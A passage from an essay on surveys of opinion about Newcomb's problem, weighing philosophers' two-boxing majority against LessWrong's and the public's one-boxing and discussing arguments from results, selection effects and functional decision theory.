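Counting votes doesn't help here, because specialists in philosophy of religion and the faculty as a whole strongly favour opposite conclusions. In 2009, 47 respondents listed philosophy of religion as a specialty. If 40 of them took a side, theism led by about 23 votes, and the calculation with 55% reliability gives odds of roughly 100 to 1 in its favour. The faculty as a whole favoured atheism by about 678 to 136, for which the same calculation gives odds of more than 10^47 to 1 in favour of atheism.

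The surveyors discussed this problem when they reported the 2020 results. They thought there was perhaps a case for giving specialists extra weight if specialising changes people's views, rather than their views leading them to specialise. But they couldn't tell from their data which had happened, or whether specialists' opinions were closer to the truth.

Decision theorists probably aren't self-selected in the way philosophers of religion are. Many people have firm religious beliefs long before they study philosophy, and those beliefs give them a reason to choose philosophy of religion. Hardly anyone is committed to two-boxing that early. More than half of the undergraduates in the open survey didn't know Newcomb's problem well enough to answer, so most future decision theorists presumably form their opinion while studying decision theory.

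Selection could work less directly, though. Students who find causal reasoning natural may enjoy a field whose standard theory is built on it, while those who think the theory gets Newcomb's problem wrong may lose interest and specialise in something else. Shulman reports that decision theorists are more likely than faculty in general to be atheists and physicalists, and to think that free will is compatible with determinism. A course in decision theory seems unlikely to produce any of these differences, so the field probably does attract a particular kind of philosopher. It is less clear that this explains the votes, because the link between atheism and two-boxing is so weak that the larger share of atheists among specialists could account for only a small part of their higher rate of two-boxing.

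The majority among decision theorists deserves more weight than the one among philosophers of religion, but less than it would if philosophers had been randomly assigned to study decision theory. Researchers could help separate the effect of learning from the effect of selection by asking students for their answer before and after a first course in decision theory and recording which students continued in the subject.

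### What philosophers already expected

Philosophers also learned little from the result. In the metasurvey, a companion exercise in which philosophers guessed the survey's results, the average guess at the two-box share was almost exactly right. Newcomb's problem was one of only five questions out of thirty on which the average guess was within 1.2 points of the actual result. A one-boxer who had already allowed for being in a minority of about that size had no reason to change their mind when the results came out.

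Individual guesses were much less accurate, so someone who had expected an even split or a three-to-one majority learned something from the survey. A philosopher who already knew about the majority but had never considered whether it mattered would still need to do so, because knowing about it already doesn't make it any less relevant as evidence.

The accurate average guess is another reason to doubt that the votes were independent. If philosophers had a fair idea of which way their colleagues leaned, some who were unsure may have leaned the same way. The survey didn't ask respondents whether other people's opinions had influenced theirs, so we don't know how many of the 292 votes this affected.

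## How one-boxers reply

Users of LessWrong, the forum where Shulman posted the argument from expert opinion, favor one box far more heavily than philosophers favor two. In the forum's 2012 survey, 726 respondents took one box and 78 took two. Another 379 were unsure, didn't understand the question or left it blank. Among those who took a side, 90% chose one box, compared with 40% of the philosophers who took a side in 2009.

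Shulman gives these figures in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, along with a smaller poll about confidence. More than half of respondents were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident. Anyone that confident needs a reason to discount the decision theorists who disagree. Some one-boxers say that results matter more than votes, others that the experts are unreliable on this question, and others that other groups favor one-boxing.

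### Results against votes

The best-known reply is that the problem can be settled without a survey, because one-boxers obviously end up with more money. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the question one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped LessWrong, generalized the argument into the standard that rational agents should win. He and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to consider what would happen if FDT recommended each act. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper, describes its motivation in *On Functional Decision Theory* as the idea that the rationality of a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how good it is for the agent. Two-boxing fails that test regardless of how many philosophers endorse it.

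Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer but deny that they chose better. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis and James Joyce gave much the same answer. On their view, the million was never available to the two-boxer, so failing to get it is no criticism of the choice.

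Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play against the 99% predictor:

| Opaque box | One-boxers | Each gets | Two-boxers | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 990 | $1,000,000 | 10 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | 10 | $0 | 990 | $1,000 |
| Average | | $990,000 | | $11,000 |

Two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose opaque box had the same contents, whether it was full or empty. They get less on average only because nearly all of them faced an empty box. Both sides accept all the numbers in the table, but they disagree about whether to judge a choice by the averages or by comparing people whose boxes had the same contents.

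Joyce also explains why a two-boxer may feel torn. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes Joyce's distinction between an act's "auspiciousness" (how good the news of it would be) and its "efficacy" (how good its effects would be). Two-boxers can take both boxes and still hope to learn that they took only one, since that would almost certainly mean they were rich. Most ordinary two-boxers don't seem to think this way. In the paper's second experiment, participants imagined waking up unable to remember their choice, and 56 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had two-boxed. Joyce's distinction could still be correct, but it probably isn't why people without philosophical training take both boxes.

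A commenter on Shulman's post, defending Yudkowsky's approach, rejected the objection that Newcomb's problem unfairly punishes rational people. For any decision theory, one could invent a problem that fines its users, and their losses would not be evidence against the theory. The commenter argued that Newcomb's problem is different because the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how. An agent who took one box because it came first in alphabetical order would get the million too. An unfair predictor would inspect the agent's code and punish followers of CDT, while sparing agents who took both boxes for some other reason.

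This answers the charge that the problem discriminates against a theory, but two-boxers also object that the predictor filled the box before the agent chose. The same commenter concedes that CDT does best on problems where the payoff depends only on the physical act. The two sides therefore need to agree on which problems are a proper test, and they can't settle that by comparing winnings.

It is also hard to define a fair test. Another commenter imagined a predictor that first watches how agents behave on a separate problem. It then offers each agent a choice between $1 and a second prize, which is worth $100 to agents who behaved differently from the best possible decision-maker and $2 to those who behaved the same, so the best decision-maker does badly. One suggested fix was to make the payoff depend only on the agent's choice in the problem at hand, which would exclude this case and keep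 Newcomb's.

In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz tries to build a case in which two-boxers end up richer, which Lewis had conjectured nobody could do. A pensioner cares only about how much money they can spend today. Every morning they receive a payment and then face a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and possibly $100 in the opaque one. The payment is $1,000 if they took both boxes the day before and $100 otherwise. EDT recommends taking one box, since today's payment has already arrived and tomorrow's doesn't matter to the pensioner. People who follow EDT therefore have $200 on most days, while two-boxers have $1,010.

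Schwarz argues that one-boxers shouldn't conclude from the original problem that they choose better, just as two-boxers shouldn't conclude that from this case. The case is awkward for EDT, but less so for someone who adopts whichever policy makes its followers richest, since that person could take both boxes here and one box in Newcomb's problem.

The argument from results is a further problem for EDT if both boxes are transparent. People who take one box still mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000. But an agent who can see the money learns nothing more about it from choosing, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. FDT recommends taking one even when the agent sees the million. Schwarz objects that an agent who sees the million does better by taking both, as does one who sees an empty box. How well a theory performs therefore depends on whether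 one counts only what its followers gain from the choice in front of them or also which choices they tend to face. A one-boxer who relies on results has to defend the second way of counting, which, if correct, supports something like FDT.

Decision theorists know this argument well. When someone on LessWrong offered it as a reason to ignore them, another participant replied that most people who study the question had considered it and not found it decisive. That is a fair reply to anyone who has only just encountered the argument, but it should carry less weight with a one-boxer who has worked through Lewis's and Joyce's answers and can say where they fail.

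### Doubts about the experts

In the same discussion, the one-boxer suggested that people who debate Newcomb's problem for a living might not want anyone to settle it, and said that asking them about it is like asking priests whether God exists. The other participant replied that decision theorists have plenty of other topics to work on and probably had no convictions about decision theory before they began studying it.

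The charge is weak even without that answer. A wish to keep the debate alive might explain why philosophers stay divided, but not why more of them choose two boxes. Spohn contributed to the literature by abandoning two-boxing, so specialists can also advance their careers by defending one-boxing.

Earlier in the exchange, the one-boxer had gone further, arguing that because philosophers two-box, their opinions about free will deserve little weight. This argument assumes that one-boxing is correct, so it can't help anyone who is still trying to find out whether it is.

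Rob Bensinger makes a more careful case in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Bensinger thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong" about the problem and looked at whether other fields did better, using the 2020 respondents from departments comparable to those of 2009. These are some of the fields, leaving out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem:

| Field | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
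|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Gender, race and sexuality | 13 | 23% | 54% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |

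Decision theorists had the largest lead for two boxes, and only specialists in aesthetics and ancient philosophy favoured one box. Bensinger tentatively guessed that historians of philosophy, aestheticians and applied ethicists answer more like the general public because they have had less exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy. That would also fit the larger lead for two boxes in more elite departments. But Bensinger would then have expected philosophers of gender, race and sexuality to lean toward one box too, and they were among the groups that favoured two boxes most strongly.

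The exceptions are also very small. One-boxers led by about seven people to five in ancient philosophy and by about four to three in aesthetics. If specialists in ancient philosophy had the same views as everyone else in these departments, there would still be about a 15% chance that seven or more of the twelve who took a side would favour one box. Bensinger compared more than two dozen fields, so a couple of reversals like these are unsurprising. Bensinger acknowledges that a single email thread among colleagues could have produced some of the results.

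Bensinger offered a different explanation for fields such as cognitive science, whose members know analytic philosophy well. He suggested that they may reason well enough to see through the arguments for two-boxing. A reader objected that the two explanations together could account for almost any ranking, since contact with analytic philosophy could raise or lower a field's rank. Bensinger largely agreed that this flexibility makes the guess less credible. The ranking also assumes that one-boxing is correct, because it scores each field by how much money its members would win. A two-boxer could read the same table as showing that people choose better the more decision theory they know.

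Elga's *Newcomb University* (2020) presents the suspicion about expert training as a one-act play. Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, is showing a potential donor around a laboratory and keeps sticking a finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it. If it predicts a touch, it gives a shock for touching and a slightly worse shock for not touching. If it predicts no touch, it gives no shocks but plays a pleasant melody for anyone who touches it. Touching is therefore better whichever prediction the outlet has made, just as taking both boxes is. The outlets are so accurate that Causey gets a shock every time, and nobody has ever heard the melody.

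Children and first-year students walk past unharmed. A cat that gets a shock from an outlet learns to leave outlets alone. The donor observes that only the experts in avoiding shocks receive them. Causey agrees and regrets that the students haven't yet taken the advanced course.

The second scene does the same to the other side. To spare the donor pain, Professor Evidentia prepares to fire a stun gun at her. A machine has predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and if it predicted that she wouldn't, it gave the donor twenty shocks last week. Firing now would be good news about last week, although it can't change what happened then. When the donor tries to say whether she received the shocks, Evidentia covers her ears, because if she knew, she would see no point in firing.

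The donor concludes that both professors are irrational. They reply that many decision theorists would defend one or the other, but almost none would condemn both, because the two cases have the same structure. A note here cites the PhilPapers figures for specialists. Elga disagrees with the donor and suspects that the details of the stories mislead people about at least one case. For instance, a reader may find it hard to believe that Causey's outlets aren't ordinary. Elga concludes that defenders of either theory should explain why the opposite answer is so tempting. For one-boxers, that means explaining why two-boxing attracts so many specialists.

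### Polls of other groups

One-boxers can also point out that most large polls outside philosophy favour their answer. All of these samples were self-selected:

| Poll | Responses | One box | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American*, 1974 | 652 | 74% | Readers who wrote in after Martin Gardner discussed the problem |
| *The Guardian*, 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | Readers who voted online |
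| Veritasium, 2026 | over 24,000 | about 67% | The audience of a science video channel |

Gardner heard from 483 readers who took one box. His readers had just read an argument for each side, so their letters partly reflect which argument they found more persuasive. The Veritasium result comes from Yost and Mebius's March 2026 video, *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, which also reports the *Guardian* figures.

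Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find. Professional philosophers, especially decision theorists, tended to favour two-boxing, while other groups mostly came closer to an even split and leaned toward one-boxing. The largest samples were the most evenly divided, though the later Veritasium poll doesn't fit that pattern. Some of the largest one-box majorities came from LessWrong's surveys or from groups that resemble its readers.

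Giving every vote in these polls equal weight would lead to absurd results. One-boxers led by roughly 2,200 votes in the *Guardian* poll, while two-boxers led by 94 among the 2009 faculty. If every voter were independent and 55% likely to be right, the newspaper readers' votes would far outweigh the philosophers'. Hardly anyone would accept that, because many of the readers had presumably first seen the problem a few minutes before voting.

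Public opinion also depends heavily on how the question is put. In the first experiment in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, 84 of 99 participants took one box, but in the second only 31 of 92 did. To rule out backwards causation, the second version said that the predictor worked from information gathered beforehand. It also asked participants what they would receive in all four combinations of choice and prediction, while the first asked only about the two in which the predictor was right. The authors think these extra questions made most of the difference, since an earlier experiment had also tried to rule out backwards causation and 65% of participants still took one box.

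That comparison is imperfect because the experiments recruited people through different websites, and each excluded more than two thirds of its participants, many for failing attention or comprehension checks. A one-boxer could also say that asking about the predictor's mistakes makes those rare cases seem more important than they are. Still, one-boxing fell from 85% to 34% after such small changes, so the participants don't have a settled opinion to weigh against the philosophers'.

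One-boxers in these polls may not be rejecting CDT. The paper discusses Dilip Ninan's suggestion that people give a little credence to the idea that their choice affects the box. If the choice did control the contents, taking one box would gain $999,000, and if it didn't, taking one box would lose $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box to anyone who thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance of such control. Schwarz found, when teaching the problem to undergraduates, that few of the one-boxers in the class followed EDT either.

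*Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, takes the near-even splits among philosophers and *Guardian* readers as a sign that the disagreement partly reflects temperament. On this view, people accept the same premises but differ over what those premises imply about the world they are in, and each answer is consistent with the interpretation behind it. If so, a majority in any of these polls, including those that favour one box, is little evidence of a right answer.

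### Why LessWrong favours one box

One-boxers who explain the philosophers' majority by training and culture have to consider the same explanation for one-boxing on LessWrong. Shulman, who one-boxes, raised this possibility. Almost every LessWrong post on decision theory had argued for one box or assumed it. Readers were on average less philosophically sophisticated than professional philosophers, and they faced social pressure to one-box. Shulman thought opinion might move toward two boxes if academic decision theorists came to the forum to argue for them, or if the pressure eased.

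Shulman had also wondered whether LessWrong's readers were hedging, which could mean taking one box while doubting that it was correct. The poll about confidence was a weak test of this, and most of those who answered claimed near certainty.

The commenters disagreed about the cause. One credited Yudkowsky's forceful arguments. Another had found one-boxing obvious before reading Yudkowsky, and thought the forum attracted people who already reasoned that way. A third suspected groupthink, having seen forums with similar aims settle on quite different positions. This commenter suggested polling people who resembled LessWrong's readers but had never read about the problem there. Without such a poll, the 726 to 78 split could reflect anything from good arguments to conformity, and it is no better than the philosophers' 292 to 198 as a count of independent judgments.

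Shulman thought LessWrong's readers might know something that philosophers had overlooked. Computer scientists study games between programs that can read each other's code. Such a program is in much the same position as a person facing the predictor, because the other player can work out what it will do and respond accordingly. Designers of these programs have to think about which way of deciding will do well, and that may make one-boxing seem more natural. Several philosophers had told Shulman that related work, on causal models that represent uncertainty about logical facts, was a real contribution to decision theory.

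A two-boxer can accept all of this as advice about designing agents. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider how others will respond to its dispositions, but denies that this settles which act is rational once the boxes are filled. The best design also depends on the agent's surroundings, since an engineer who expected someone to punish followers of FDT would be wise not to build one. Shulman doubted that even graduate students who had read the computer science papers would come close to LessWrong's nine-to-one split.
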